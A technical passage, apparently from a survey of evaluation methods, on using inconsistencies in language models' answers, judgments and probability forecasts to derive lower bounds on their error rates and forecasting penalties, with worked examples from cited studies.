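Let *φ* be the share of violations that are false. Out of *N* probes, *VN* are violations, and (1 − *φ*)*VN* of these contain at least one wrong answer. Dividing by the total number of answers, *kN*, gives

*e* ≥ *V*(1 − *φ*)/*k*.

If each probe has two answers, the violation rate *I* is 18%, and the share *φ* of violations that are not errors is 38%, correcting for those violations lowers the bound on the error rate from 9% to about 5.6%. The sharper formulas for repeated sampling need the same correction, which replaces *I* with *I*(1 − *φ*).

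To estimate *φ*, the tester can check a random sample of violations by hand. This doesn't require an answer key, because the tester only has to decide whether each question has a single correct answer, whether the relation holds, and whether the model's answers really conflict. Some violations that fail this check may still contain a wrong answer, but rejecting them only makes the bound more conservative.

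In the earlier example, 1,000 two-answer probes produced 180 violations. If the tester checks 100 of the violations and finds that 30 are false, the best estimate of *φ* is 30%, which gives a bound of 6.3%. But the sample may by chance contain a smaller share of false violations than the full set, so the tester needs an upper limit for *φ*. Hoeffding's margin for 100 checks is √(ln 20/200), or about 12.2 percentage points. With 95% confidence, *φ* is at most 42.2%, and the error rate is at least 18% × 57.8%/2, or about 5.2%.

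This result covers the 2,000 answers collected. To extend it to a larger pool of questions, the tester must also allow for chance in *V*, for example by accepting a 2.5% risk of error for each of *V* and *φ*. The lower limit for *V* is then 13.7%, the upper limit for *φ* is 43.6%, and the bound is about 3.9%. Checking all 180 violations would do better because it removes the uncertainty about *φ*. If 54 were false, the remaining 126 would give a bound of 6.3% for the collected answers and about 4.4% for the pool.

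The checked sample must contain the same mix of violations as the test. Suppose half the probes use a relation that the model violates 40% of the time, with 10% of the violations false. The other half use a relation that it violates 4% of the time, with 70% false. The overall violation rate is 22%, and the simple average of the two false shares is 40%, which would put the rate of real violations at 22% × 0.6 = 13.2%. The real violation rates for the two relations are actually 36% and 1.2%, which average 18.6%. If the more commonly violated relation had the larger false share, the simple average would instead make the bound too high. Cho and colleagues checked three violations for each combination of model, task and relation, so their 62% is a simple average, and multiplying it by their 18% does not give a firm bound.

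A value of *φ* measured on one model may also be wrong for another. Suppose the test reports a violation on 2% of the probes that have no real one. If 18% of probes contain real violations, about 8% of the reported violations are false, but if a better model has them on only 2% of probes, about half are false. As *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) points out, a larger hand-checked sample narrows the margin of error but still has to match the data being corrected.

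Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction that allows for mistakes in both directions. Applied to violations, it needs the share *s* of real violations that an automatic checker reports and the share *c* of other probes that it correctly passes. The rate of real violations is then

(*V* + *c* − 1)/(*s* + *c* − 1).

To account for real violations that the checker missed, the tester also has to check some passed probes by hand. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from both the test and the hand-checked sample.

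*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the same formula to GPT-5.4's judgements of whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. On a hand-labelled sample, the model correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. It wrongly judged three dissimilar pairs to be similar, a false-alarm rate of 3.2%, so the corrected rate is zero whenever the model reports similarity in 3.2% of pairs or fewer. The study calculated the margin of error by resampling whole papers instead of single pairs, and a tester can do the same with stories or templates.

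### Strict and loose relations

The corrected bound helps in choosing between strict relations, which find fewer mistakes, and loose ones, whose violations need checking by hand. Suppose a model breaks a strict relation on 6% of two-answer probes, which gives a bound of 3% without hand-checking. A looser relation has a violation rate of 20%, but 40 of 100 checked violations turn out not to be errors. With Hoeffding's margin, its bound is about 4.8%, so the looser relation is worth the extra work. If 70 of the 100 were not errors, the bound would be only 1.8%, and the strict relation would be better.

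Strict relations can still reveal many errors. In Cho and colleagues' tests, adding spaces to the input produced violations 12% of the time, compared with 19% for replacing words with synonyms. In *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), Zhang, Koyejo and Yang tested newer models by placing a long string of made-up words before each question, which should not change the correct answer. GPT-5.5's overall accuracy changed by at most 0.9 percentage points on any of four benchmarks, but its accuracy on individual questions, measured over repeated attempts, rose or fell by an average of up to 4.9 points. The largest average change among the eight models was 13.6 points. Zhang and colleagues also had three language models flag ambiguous questions and found no correlation between ambiguity and these changes.

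## Counting the wrong answers behind overlapping violations

Suppose a tester asks one yes/no question in ten wordings and compares the first answer with each of the other nine. If the model answers no to the first wording and yes to the rest, the tester counts nine violations, but the first answer could be the only wrong one. If the tester instead asks nine unrelated questions in two wordings each, and the model contradicts itself every time, no two violations share an answer, so at least nine answers are wrong.

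The bound *V*/*k* can overstate the number of wrong answers to the ten wordings. Every probe is violated and contains two answers, so the formula gives 50%. That would make five of the ten distinct answers wrong, when there may be only one mistake. To count distinct wrong answers, the tester has to check which violations share an answer.

### Drawing violations as links

Draw a dot for each answer and a link between any two answers that together break a relation. Database researchers call this drawing a conflict graph. If a relation involves three answers, as transitivity does, the link joins all three dots and the drawing is a conflict hypergraph. Each violation contains at least one wrong answer, so the wrong answers taken together touch every link. The tester doesn't know which answers these are, but can work out how few there could be:

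- Pick violations that share no answer and count them. Each needs a wrong answer of its own, so any such selection gives a valid bound, and a larger selection gives a better one.
- Find the smallest set of answers that touches every link, known as a minimum vertex cover (when links join two answers) or a minimum hitting set (in general). The wrong answers are themselves a set that touches every link, so there can't be fewer of them than this.
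- Solve a linear program. Give each answer a weight between 0 and 1 so that the weights on every link add up to at least 1, and make the total weight as small as possible. A weight of 1 for each wrong answer and 0 for each right one would meet these conditions, so the smallest total is at most the number of wrong answers.

Suppose a tester asks a model three times what year the Titanic sank, and it answers 1911, 1912 and 1913. Any two of these answers conflict, so drawing each answer as a point and each conflict as a line gives a triangle.

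| Method | Lower bound | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint violations | 1 | Any two links share an answer |
| Linear program | 1.5, rounded up to 2 | A weight of ½ on each answer is enough |
| Smallest touching set | 2 | A single answer leaves one link untouched |

Two is the best possible bound, since one of the answers may be right. With ten different answers to one question, counting disjoint violations and solving the linear program both give a lower bound of 5, while the smallest set that includes an answer from every violation has 9 answers.

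When a tester samples one question repeatedly, the smallest touching set contains every sample except those that gave the most common answer. If ten samples split 6, 3 and 1, at least four are wrong. Counting disagreements gives a weaker bound. Of the 45 pairs of samples, 27 disagree, and each sample belongs to nine pairs, so this count proves only that at least three samples are wrong.

### Minimum repair

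The size of the smallest touching set can undercount the errors that the relations imply. Let A, B, C and D be four wordings of one yes/no question, to which a model answers 1, 0, 1 and 0 (1 for yes, 0 for no). The tester compares A with B, A with C, and B with D. Only A and B disagree, so there is one link, and the smallest touching set contains one answer. But the three relations together require all four answers to be the same, and the model said yes twice and no twice, so at least two answers are wrong. Changing only A to match B would make A disagree with C, and changing only B to match A would make B disagree with D.

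A consistent assignment gives one answer to every question in the probe set without breaking any relation. The minimum repair, *M*, is the smallest number of the model's answers that must change to reach a consistent assignment. In the example, the only two consistent assignments are yes to all four questions or no to all four. Reaching either one takes two changes, so *M* = 2.

*M* can never exceed the true number of wrong answers, *E*. The relations hold of the correct answers, so the answer key is a consistent assignment. Correcting each wrong answer turns the model's answers into the key and takes exactly *E* changes. *M* is the smallest number of changes that reaches any consistent assignment, so *M* ≤ *E*. Dividing by the number of distinct answers, *n*, gives a bound on the error rate:

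*e* ≥ *M*/*n*

The choice of questions and relations limits how large *M* can get. A repair has to change at least one answer on every link, so *M* is also at least as large as the smallest touching set:

disjoint violations ≤ linear program ≤ smallest touching set ≤ *M* ≤ *E*

The smallest touching set falls short of *M* when the tester draws only the relations that were checked directly. In the example, A = D, B = C and C = D also follow, and the model's answers break all three. Adding them gives a ring of four links, whose smallest touching set has two answers. In general, the size of the smallest touching set equals *M* if the drawing links every group of answers that can't all be correct together but could be if any one were left out. Once a set touches all those groups, the remaining answers can all be correct together, so changing only the answers in the set is enough.

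A badly written relation can inflate the minimum repair more than the smallest touching set. Suppose a model correctly answers yes to ten wordings of one question and no to ten wordings of another. The tester requires the answers within each group to agree, but mistakenly also requires one answer from the first group to agree with one from the second. The test then reports one false violation. The smallest touching set has one answer, but the minimum repair is ten, because one whole group would have to change. A single false relation can add at most one to the smallest touching set. The minimum repair also depends on relations that the answers satisfy, so a tester who reports *M* should check every relation in a cluster by hand, including those with no violation.

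A minimum repair does not identify the wrong answers either. In the example with four wordings, changing the yeses takes as few changes as changing the noes. Gui and Shen (2026), in *How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?*, treat the consistent assignments as an error-correcting code. If each answer to a yes/no question is wrong independently, with the same probability below one half, the consistent assignment closest to the model's answers is the most likely to be true. That assumption is doubtful for paraphrases, because a model may get them wrong for the same reason, but the inequality *M* ≤ *E* holds without it.

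Gui and Shen study systems that save queries by skipping any question whose answer follows from earlier ones. In one example, a system has three citation records, A, B and C, for the same publication. A model correctly says that A and B match and wrongly says that B and C differ. The system infers, without asking, that A and C differ. Two of the three conclusions are wrong, but all three are consistent with each other, so their minimum repair is zero. If the system had asked about A and C and received the correct answer, the three answers would have broken transitivity. A tester therefore needs to ask the questions that such a system would skip.

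### Computing the count

Finding the smallest touching set is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. Minimum repair is also NP-hard in general, but some common cases are easy. If every relation requires two yes/no answers to match or to differ, each connected cluster of questions has only two consistent sets of answers. The tester counts the changes needed to reach each set and takes the smaller number. Hard cases arise when many answers exclude one another. Even then, the tester can solve unconnected clusters separately and add the results.

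If the clusters are too large for an exact solution, it matters whether an approximation is too high or too low. Bertossi (2018), in *Repair-Based Degrees of Database Inconsistency*, measures a database's inconsistency by the smallest share of its records that must be deleted to remove all conflicts. This equals the size of the smallest touching set divided by the number of answers. Fast algorithms can find a touching set at most *k* times the smallest size, where *k* is the number of answers in the largest violation, and no known fast algorithm guarantees a smaller constant factor. Since this set may be too large, the tester has to divide its size by *k* to get a lower bound on the number of errors. If every violation links two answers and the algorithm returns a set of 30, the tester can conclude only that there are at least 15 errors. The linear program's result can be too low by the same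 factor but never too high, so it needs no correction.

Livshits, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Properties of Inconsistency Measures for Databases*, illustrate these measures with a table of five airports, four of them in Key West. Airports in the same municipality must have the same country and continent, and airports in the same country must have the same continent. Starting from a clean table, they made one copy with four altered values and another with three:

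| | First copy | Second copy |
|---|---|---|
| Altered values | 4 | 3 |
| Records with an altered value | 3 | 2 |
| Conflicting pairs of records | 7 | 5 |
| Linear program | 2.5 | 2 |
| Fewest records to delete | 3 | 2 |
| Fewest values to change | 4 | 3 |

Both copies have more conflicts than errors, but the two kinds of repair give the exact numbers of faulty records and faulty values. The repair counts are exact because the errors in this example do not hide one another. In the first copy, a different set of four changes would also restore consistency, so the repair gives the right number of errors without locating them.

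The number of conflicts also falls unevenly as errors are corrected. In a construction from Livshits and colleagues, one record conflicts with *n* others, and there are also *n* separate conflicting pairs. Deleting the shared record removes *n* conflicts at once, while deleting a record from one of the pairs removes only one. With *n* = 9, the construction combines the two tests at the start of this section, and its 18 violations prove at least ten errors.

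### Repairing a model's answers in BeliefBank

Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021), in *BeliefBank*, used a related calculation to correct a model's answers. They asked Macaw, a question-answering model, whether 12,525 simple statements about 85 animals and plants were true. They also collected 2,612 rules, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail" and "if X is a bird, X is not a fish". They then applied weighted MaxSAT, a method that gives each answer and rule a weight and looks for the true/false values that minimize the total weight of the answers and rules violated. An answer's weight depended on the model's confidence in it.

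For example, Macaw labeled both "a pine is a plant" and "a pine is a vertebrate" as true, which the rules forbid. Rejecting "a pine is a plant" would have conflicted with other answers, such as "a pine is a tree", so the solver rejected "a pine is a vertebrate". Over the whole set, consistency rose to about 95%, and accuracy, measured by F1, rose from 69.3 to 85.8. F1 combines the share of the model's "true" answers that are right with the share of true statements it labels as true. Macaw is an old model that labeled nearly every true statement correctly. Most of its errors were false statements labeled as true, such as "a poodle is a bathroom", and the rules were good at catching these.

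The solver also made new mistakes. The model had correctly said that a rat is not a cat, but it had also said that rats have tails and catch mice. Under several weak rules, these features were evidence that an animal is a cat, and together those rules outweighed the strong rule against it, so the solver changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

The number of answers that Kassner and colleagues' solver changes is not a lower bound on the number of errors, because some of their rules have exceptions and the weights can make the solver change several uncertain answers instead of one confident answer. To find the minimum repair with the same software, a tester can keep only the rules without exceptions, require the solver to satisfy all of them, and give every answer a weight of 1.

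### Cycles in a judge's preferences

When a model compares items in pairs, the minimum repair is called the minimum feedback arc set. To find it, the tester draws an arrow from the winner of each comparison to the loser and arranges the items in a line. If the comparisons are consistent, some order makes every arrow point forwards. Otherwise, the tester looks for the order with the fewest arrows pointing backwards, and those arrows form the set. If the items have a true ranking, the arrows that point backwards in that order are exactly the model's wrong comparisons, so the model has made at least as many errors as there are arrows in the set.

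There can be many more cycles than wrong answers. If a judge compares every pair of eight texts and its only error is to prefer the worst to the best, each of the other six texts forms a cycle with those two, so one error produces six cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports how often judges of long answers produce cycles, with rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Nobody can convert these rates into a minimum repair without knowing how the cycles overlap.

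Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four older models judge summaries of 30 articles. For each article, the judges compared eight summaries in all 28 possible pairs, three times per pair, separately for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Eight summaries form 56 groups of three. Depending on the judge and the criterion, between 0.8% and 4.1% of these groups were cycles, but between 33% and 67% of articles had at least one.

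Counting the articles that contain a cycle can give a tighter bound than counting the cycles themselves. When Llama 3.1 70B judged fluency, 3.3% of groups were cycles. Each group has three comparisons, so *V*/*k* gives an error rate of at least 1.1%. But 20 of the 30 articles had a cycle, and cycles from different articles share no comparisons. If each article's summaries have a true ranking, at least 20 of the 840 comparisons, or 2.4%, were wrong.

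The worst case was an article on which Mistral Small 3.1's coherence judgments formed cycles in 17 of the 56 groups. Each comparison belongs to six groups, so at least three of the 28 comparisons must be wrong. The number of wins per summary gives a higher lower bound, because it determines the number of cycles. Only four lists of win totals produce 17 cycles among eight summaries. A ranking has totals of 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the two lists closest to it are (5, 5, 4, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2) and (5, 4, 4, 4, 4, 3, 2, 2). Reversing a comparison moves one win from one summary to another, so reaching a ranking takes at least five reversals. If a true ranking exists, the judge got at least five of the 28 comparisons wrong, or about 18%.

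Gupta and Kumar also tested whether ranking by the minimum feedback arc set agreed better with human rankings of coherence than ranking by number of wins did. Agreement rose for one judge, fell for another and stayed the same for two. They explain that most articles had few comparisons to reverse.

Liu and colleagues suggest telling genuinely cyclic preferences from random mistakes by looking for cycles that recur across samples or that several judges agree on. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) applies feedback arc sets to matters of taste, where backward arrows measure a judge's inconsistency but not its errors. The study uses a fast approximation, which may find more backward arrows than the minimum. This is acceptable for its comparison of judges' choices with random ones, but a lower bound on errors requires the exact minimum or an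 estimate known not to exceed it.

### When only the totals are known

Sometimes a tester knows how often each judge gave each answer but not which questions the answers belong to. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, handles this case with an integer linear program, a linear program whose variables must be whole numbers. The unknowns are how many questions in the key have each correct answer and, within each of those groups of questions, how often a judge gave each answer. The judge's counts must add up to the judge's known totals and to the totals in the key.

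A single judge's yes and no totals give little information about its accuracy. On ten yes/no questions, there are 286 possible combinations of four counts: right yeses, wrong yeses, right noes and wrong noes. If the judge said yes four times and no six times, 35 combinations remain, but they still range from every answer being right to every answer being wrong.

Two judges' totals can conflict. Corrada-Emmanuel uses 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which judges choose the better of two models' replies or call a tie. The judges here are GPT-4 and the benchmark's creators, and a vote of human experts serves as the answer key:

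| | First reply better | Second reply better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's creators | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-4 | 4 | 18 | 3 |
| Answer key | 4 | 14 | 7 |

Suppose the tester does not have the key, and the second reply is really better in *Q* comparisons. GPT-4 chose the second reply 18 times, so at least 18 − *Q* of its answers are wrong. The creators chose it only 10 times, so they missed it at least *Q* − 10 times. The two judges together therefore made at least eight errors, whatever *Q* is. Comparing their answers question by question raises the bound to nine, because they disagreed on nine comparisons and at least one of them was wrong each time. According to the key, 21 of their 50 answers were wrong.

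Corrada-Emmanuel uses the totals to build an alarm. The tester sets a standard, such as that each judge must be right more than half the time on each kind of question. The program then checks all 351 ways in which the 25 correct answers can divide among the three options. The alarm goes off if none of them allows both judges to meet the standard, but it does not identify which judge has failed. It also assumes that a correct key exists, which is uncertain here because human experts on MT-Bench agree with one another only about 80% of the time.

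The paper reports that these totals would set off the alarm for any standard above 46%, and *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025), an earlier paper by Corrada-Emmanuel, reports an alarm at 50%. Both figures are wrong. Suppose that, according to the key, the first reply was better in 6 comparisons, the second was better in 15, and 4 were ties. The creators could then have been right on 5, 10 and 4 of these, respectively, and GPT-4 could have been right on 4, 15 and 3. Both judges would be right at least two-thirds of the time on each kind of comparison, so the alarm should not go off at 50%.

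The totals do rule out both judges being right more than two-thirds of the time on every kind. If they were, the key could favour the first reply in at most 5 comparisons, because GPT-4 chose it only 4 times. It could favour the second reply in at most 14, because the creators chose it 10 times, and it could have at most 4 ties, because GPT-4 declared only 3. Those limits add up to 23, fewer than the 25 comparisons made. According to the human experts, GPT-4 recognised only one of the seven ties, so it failed the 50% standard, but the totals alone cannot prove this.

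Totals can also hide disagreement completely. In Corrada-Emmanuel's example, two judges each choose the first reply 10 times and call 10 ties, but never give the same answer to the same question. Their totals are identical, so the totals alone don't reveal any errors. But at least one judge must be wrong on each of the 20 questions, so at least 20 of their 40 answers are wrong.

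## Lower bounds for probability forecasts

If a model forecasts a 70% chance of rain and it rains, the forecast was neither simply right nor simply wrong. Outcomes coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no almost never equal the forecasts, so using them as the answer key would count nearly every forecast as an error. The true probability would be a better answer key, but nobody can observe it, even after the event.

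A tester could round each forecast to yes or no and apply *V*/*k* to the rounded answers, but this loses a lot of information. A forecast of 51% would count the same as 99%. Forecasts of 90% for an event and 30% for its negation would pass as consistent, because they round to yes and no. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) argues that right-or-wrong accuracy is better suited to questions with a fixed answer, such as whether a picture shows a cat, than to future events, which are partly random. Researchers therefore usually score a forecast by its distance from the outcome, and contradictions between forecasts give a lower bound on that score rather than on an error rate.

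### Coherence and the Brier score

A set of forecasts is coherent if a single probability distribution could produce all of them. Forecasts of 0.6 for an event and 0.4 for its negation are coherent, but forecasts of 0.6 for both are not, because the two probabilities must add up to 1.

The most common score for forecasts is the Brier score, which *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) defines as (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the forecast and *y* is the outcome. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) calls the sum of the scores for a set of events the "penalty".

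The Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule, which means forecasters expect the lowest penalty when they state the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event has a probability of 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24 for stating 0.6 and 0.2425 for stating 0.65. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not proper, since the same person would expect a penalty of 0.48 for stating 0.6 but only 0.47 for stating 0.65.

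### A better forecast whatever happens

For every incoherent set of forecasts, there is a coherent set with a lower penalty in every possible outcome. No set of forecasts has a lower penalty than a coherent set in every possible outcome. The statistician Bruno de Finetti began this line of work with the Brier score, and Predd and colleagues proved the result for every continuous proper scoring rule.

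The table shows the Brier penalties for three pairs of forecasts:

| Forecasts for an event and its negation | Penalty if the event happens | Penalty if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.0002 | 1.9602 |

The forecast pair (0.6, 0.6) is incoherent, and (0.5, 0.5) has a penalty 0.02 lower in either outcome. If we plot each pair as a point, the possible outcomes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent pairs lie on the straight line between them. The penalty is the squared distance from the forecast to the outcome. The coherent point nearest to (0.6, 0.6) is (0.5, 0.5), and the path to it meets the line at a right angle. By Pythagoras' theorem, moving there reduces the squared distance to each outcome by the square of the distance moved, 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

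With more questions, the coherent forecasts fill a solid shape whose corners are possible outcomes. Moving an incoherent forecast to the nearest point of this shape lowers the penalty by at least the squared distance moved. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) states the same guarantee for other proper scoring rules, each with its own measure of distance.

The true probabilities are coherent, just as an answer key is a consistent assignment. They can't be closer to the model's forecasts than the nearest coherent set is, so the squared distance to that set is a lower bound on the squared error. It does the same job for forecasts as the minimum repair does for yes/no answers. Suppose a model gives *p* for an event and *q* for its negation, and the event's true probability is *t*. The squared error of the pair is

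(*p* − *t*)² + (*q* − (1 − *t*))² = (*p* + *q* − 1)²/2 + 2(*m* − *t*)²,

where *m* = (1 + *p* − *q*)/2 is the nearest coherent forecast for the event. The tester can calculate the first term on the right but not the second. If the true probability is 0.8, the forecasts of 0.6 and 0.6 have a squared error of 0.20, and their incoherence reveals only 0.02 of it. *Probability Contracts* (2026) measures both the disagreement between forecasts and the error they share, using problems whose exact probabilities can be worked out by listing every possibility.

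Coherence does not put an upper limit on the penalty. The pair 0.99 and 0.01 is coherent, but if the event does not happen, its penalty is about 1.96 out of a possible 2. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives a more extreme example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%, yet is coherent on any set of questions.

### Incoherence as a guaranteed profit

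Paleka and colleagues measure incoherence by how much money a trader could make from it. If a bookmaker sold bets at incoherent prices, a trader could combine bets to profit whatever happened. At fixed prices the trader could repeat this without limit, so the measure assumes a market maker whose prices move as the trader bets. A trader who moves the price of an event from *p* to *p*′ earns log(*p*′/*p*) if the event happens and log((1 − *p*′)/(1 − *p*)) if it does not, where a negative amount is a loss.

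Suppose the prices of an event and its negation are both 0.6, and the trader moves both to 0.5. One of the two must happen. The trader loses log(0.6/0.5), about 0.182, on the one that happens and gains log(0.5/0.4), about 0.223, on the other, for a certain profit of about 0.041. The arbitrage metric is the largest profit that the trader can guarantee. For forecasts *p* and *q* of an event and its negation, it is

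*A*(*p*, *q*) = −2 log(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)).

The same profit, *A*, is also a lower bound on the total penalty under the logarithmic scoring rule. The penalty for each forecast is −log of the probability it gave to what happened, and the coherent replacement lowers the total penalty by *A*. Under this rule, unlike the Brier score, a given gap counts for more when the probabilities are close to 0 or 1. The pairs (0.5, 0.6) and (0.89, 0.01) both have sums that differ from 1 by 0.1, but *A* is about 0.01 for the first and 0.057 for the second.

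Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the guaranteed profit is at least 0.01, which is about the profit available from a forecaster who gives two rival parties a combined 110% chance of winning an election. They tolerate smaller violations because a model may give 48% on one run and 50% on the next, which is no reason to discard the model. They also use a "frequentist" metric, which compares the gap with the random error expected from a forecaster that simulates the world many times and counts how often an event occurs. The lower bound on the score needs no tolerance, because incoherence caused by noise also adds to the penalty.

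Noise does not explain all incoherence. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) increased the number of samples for Claude Haiku 4.5's forecasts of events and their negations from 4 to 24, but a gap of 0.008 to 0.010 in Brier score remained. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B each question five times, 95% of its answers were identical every time, so averaging them improved coherence only modestly.

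### Does consistency predict accuracy?

Paleka and colleagues tested whether more consistent forecasters are also more accurate. They used 242 questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold, and 1,000 that a language model wrote from news articles. All resolved between May and August 2024, after the models' training data ended. GPT-4o combined the questions into related groups, and a language model then checked the groups and rejected any whose questions were not related as intended.

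The 15 forecasters were built from GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three sizes of Llama 3.1, o1-mini and o1-preview, with some models used both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Most forecasters answered 500 groups of questions for each of ten relations. The analysis left out forecasters with a Brier score worse than 0.25 because including them would have made the correlation look stronger.

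For each relation, the table gives the correlation across forecasters between the arbitrage metric and the Brier score. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| Relation | Condition on the forecasts | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(B) if A and B mean the same | 0.57 | 0.13 |
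| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And–or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most P(A) + P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
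| Double conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A, B and C) | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten together | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The two checks built on chains of conditional probabilities predicted accuracy best. With the frequentist metric, the overall correlations were higher, at 0.85 and 0.66. Some of this correlation arises because better models are better at most things. The forecasters' error rates on college-level questions from MMLU, a general knowledge exam, also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38. The figures for single relations are imprecise because there were so few forecasters, and several of them were built on the same model.

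Even the reasoning model o1-mini failed between 18% and 66% of the checks by the arbitrage metric, depending on the relation and the set of questions.

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 mostly newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. For 100 combinations of a stock and a date, they asked separately for the probabilities of 14 events, such as the next day's return falling within a certain range. They calculated the largest profit a trader could guarantee per unit staked at fixed prices. This number equals the smallest *ε* for which the forecasts can be made coherent by changing each by at most *ε*. Since the true probabilities are coherent, at least one of the 14 forecasts must be off by *ε* or more.

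The average *ε* ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, so Mistral's worst forecast in each set was off by at least 19.9 percentage points on average. Ranking the models by *ε* gave nearly the same order as ranking them by Brier score (a rank correlation of 0.91). The Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, however, even though *ε* varied about a hundredfold. Some models' training data may also have included the outcomes, which would make their Brier scores misleadingly good.

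The result depends on which questions the tester asks and how. Adding events to a set can raise *ε* but never lower it, as long as the existing forecasts stay the same. GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence almost disappeared when Andrews and Sarkar asked all 14 questions in one query, but rose when they asked the questions separately and mentioned that the person requesting the forecast had drunk coffee that morning. Different checks can also give conflicting results for the same model. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter model to forecast, then ran Paleka and colleagues' checks. The guaranteed profit on the "and" relation fell by 75%, but consistency on negation got worse.

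### Correlation across models and the bound for one model

A correlation between incoherence and error across models does not give a bound for any one model. Suppose one model always assigns 0.5, and another assigns 0.9 to events that happen and 0.3 to their negations. The first is coherent and has a Brier score of 0.25. The second is incoherent, which proves only that its score is at least 0.01. Its actual average score is (0.01 + 0.09)/2 = 0.05, so a tester who chose the coherent model would pick the worse forecaster.

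The lower bound holds for every model, but it can be very small compared with the score. Paleka and colleagues found that the guaranteed profit from GPT-4o-mini's forecasts on negation pairs from the news questions averaged 0.036. Its logarithmic penalty was therefore at least 0.018 per question, whereas always forecasting 50% gives a penalty of 0.693 per question. The correlation may be a better guide to accuracy than this bound, but only if a new model resembles the ones already tested. Paleka and colleagues warn that their selection of forecasters was too limited to guarantee this.

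### Making forecasts coherent

Every incoherent forecast has a better coherent replacement, which suggests that correcting incoherence may improve accuracy. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* describes earlier work in which removing the incoherence within each human judge's forecasts improved that judge's accuracy.

Paleka and colleagues tried this with a system called ArbitrageForecaster. It takes a question, generates related ones, gets a forecast for each from an ordinary model, and returns the price to which a trader would move the original question. The result can still be incoherent. If a model gives 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 to three successive paraphrases, the system combines the first two into about 0.55 and the last two into about 0.65, so its forecasts for the first two paraphrases still differ. Paleka and colleagues therefore applied the procedure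 repeatedly. Using all ten relations would have cost about $2,500 per question at four rounds, so they tested only a few relations, with GPT-4o-mini as the ordinary model. The results after four rounds on news questions were:

| Relation targeted | Violation rate on that relation | Average guaranteed profit, all ten relations | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | From 43% to 9% | 0.046 | 0.201 |
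| Paraphrase | From 27% to 3% | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | From 43% to 6% and from 27% to 2% | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | From 27% to 20% | 0.017 | 0.173 |

The system became more consistent on every relation it targeted, but its accuracy sometimes improved and sometimes got worse. Targeting negation also made the system less consistent on some other relations. For example, violations of the "and" relation rose from 20% to 65%.

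This is compatible with the theorem, which guarantees a lower total penalty over all the related questions but not on each one. The Brier scores in the table cover only the original questions. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model assigns a 40% chance to a candidate winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance to the same candidate winning by at least 5%. The nearest coherent forecasts are 45% for both. If the true probabilities are 40% and 30%, the correction improves the second forecast but worsens the first, which was exactly right.

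In their results, GPT-5.1 with web search had a Brier score of 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on the negations, and (*p* + *q* − 1)² averaged 0.047. Moving each pair of forecasts to the nearest coherent pair would lower the sum of the two scores by half of that, or about 0.023. A coherent pair has the same Brier score on both questions, so both scores would be about 0.152, which is an improvement on the negations but not on the original questions.

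Yuan and colleagues also added sets of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and chains of events in which each implies the next. Moving the forecasts to the nearest values that satisfied every relation improved the Brier score on the original questions by 2.8%. Asking GPT-5.1 to reconcile its own forecasts also removed every violation but worsened the score by 4.0%.

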